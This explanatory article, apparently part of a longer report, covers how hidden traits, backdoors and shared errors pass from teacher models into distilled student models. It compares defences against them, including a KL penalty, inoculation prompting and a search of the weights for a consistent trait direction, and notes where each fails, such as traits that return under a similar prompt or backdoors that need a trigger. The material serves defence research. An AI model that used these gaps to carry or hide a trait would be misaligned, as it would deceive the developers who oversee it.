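Four of NVIDIA's five outside suppliers are Chinese, which may become a problem for developers who work with the US government. Members of Congress have proposed keeping Chinese AI out of federal agencies, for example in the No Adversarial AI Act of 2025. If lawmakers extended such a ban to models trained on the outputs of Chinese models, it would affect pipelines like NVIDIA's.

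Each new supplier, whatever its country, is another possible source of bad data, and using more teachers raises the chance that at least one has an unwanted trait. The developer should check where a model's files come from, test it for hidden triggers and limit what it can access. If the developer runs an open-weight model on its own servers, its prompts stay private and the supplier can't change the model without notice, but any backdoor already in the weights remains.

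### Alternatives that need only one lineage

A developer who decides against a second base model can choose among several other protections. The table shows which of the two harms each one addresses.

| Method | Shared errors | Hidden traits | Must the developer know the trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording prompts | No | Inconsistent | No |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | Helps against reward gaming | Large reduction in small models | No |
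| Inoculation prompting | No | Can suppress the trait in later use | Yes |
| Searching the weights for a trait | No | Worked in one model | No |
| Programmatic tests | Yes, if a program can check the answer | No | Not applicable |
| Human checks | Yes, if the reader can spot the error | Only if the trait is noticeable | No, but it helps |

Rewording the teacher's prompts before training is the simplest alternative, but it worked less reliably for mathematics problems than for lists of numbers. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried freezing some of the student's layers so that training couldn't change them. This reduced transfer without eliminating it, and the more layers they froze, the less mathematics the student learned.

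Yanagisawa and colleagues got better results by penalising the student for moving away from its original behaviour. The student minimises

loss = error in predicting the teacher's text + λ × KL(original model, student).

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the original model. The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero, so the student stays close to the original model at first and can move further from it later. Applying the penalty only near the end worked less well, probably because the student had already picked up the trait.

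They tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After training on number lists, the average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 with it. After training on solutions to mathematics problems, it rose by 3.3 points without the penalty and 0.9 with it. The students' accuracy in mathematics still rose by 22.2 points with the penalty, compared with 23.0 without it. Results varied by model. Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its improvement in mathematics, and Gemma-3-4B still picked up nearly a third of the preference.

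The penalty can also work when the trait is obvious in the data. In another experiment, the teacher solved the problems in French. Students trained with the penalty kept much of the gain in mathematics but still answered English questions in English. Changing the base model would probably not have helped here, since any model can learn to write French from French text. But the penalty limits every change, wanted or unwanted, and it can't fix a flaw the original model already had.

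In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that calls for the unwanted trait, such as "You love owls", to the training examples and leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can suppress the trait in later use. This probably works because the student learns to connect the trait with the instruction, which fits the finding by Nief and colleagues that a student mentioned wolves far less often without the system prompt it had trained with. The trait might therefore return if a user gave a similar instruction. The developer also has to know which trait to name, so the method offers little protection against an unknown flaw.

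### Searching the weights for an unknown trait

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for a hidden trait without knowing what it is. They assume that a teacher leaves its trait in everything it writes, so the trait should change a student's weights in much the same way whatever the task. Useful skills should vary more, because programming and summarising news require different ones. The method has four steps:

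1. The teacher writes several datasets, each for a different task.
2. The developer trains a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and records how its weights change.
3. For every direction in which the weights could change, the developer compares the average change with how much it varies between tasks.
4. The direction in which the change is most consistent is the suspected trait.

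If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix that describes the variation between tasks, the suspected direction is proportional to

S⁻¹Δ̄.

When changes in two directions are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each average by its variance. Suppose that four tasks move the weights by 1, 5, 1 and 5 in the direction of a skill, and by 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait. The skill has a larger average than the trait (3 versus 1) but also a larger variance (4 versus 0.01), so the skill scores 0.75 and the trait scores 100.

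Egan and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks, including number lists, code and news summaries. For a student trained on one task, they found the direction from the other nine. Removing enough of the change in that direction eliminated the preference for an animal with almost no effect on the task. They could also identify the trait by exaggerating the change, which made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France.

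They present this as the first defence that doesn't require knowing the trait, but Yanagisawa and colleagues' penalty doesn't require that either. The search's advantage is that it can reveal the trait. So far it has worked on one model trained with small LoRA adapters, where the same system prompt gave the teacher its preference in every task. It returns a direction even when there is no trait, so the developer has to check what the direction does. It could miss a trait that appears only in one subject, or a backdoor that needs a trigger. It also doesn't help against shared errors, because a false belief about a painkiller, for example, may affect only the medical data.

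### Checking answers without another language model

Programmatic tests can catch errors that every available model makes. In the medicine example, a program could compare each dose with a current drug reference and reject outdated ones, even if every model had learned the old dose. A few trusted answers can also help during reinforcement learning, as they did for Rentschler and Roberts.

These programs can be wrong too. An early version of Chen's grading program, which looked for the first answer letter in a response, misjudged models that wrote long answers. Its accuracy figure was off by 26 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 5 points on average across models. If a developer had used such a program as a reward, it would have pushed every student towards the format it could parse. Graders from other lineages would have helped only if the developer had compared their verdicts with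 the program's.

Tests of correctness don't stop hidden traits, which can pass through correct solutions, as Cloud and colleagues found.

People check answers more slowly than programs do, but they can check answers that a program can't judge, and they don't have to read the whole dataset. If 1% of the answers contain a certain error, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the error is in one answer out of 1,000, the sample has to be about 3,000. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises the error, so a pharmacist should check the doses. Nobody is likely to notice a preference for owls in lists of numbers, however many they read. People can do more to find hidden traits by questioning the finished student, though they may miss a trait that shows up only in circumstances they don't test.
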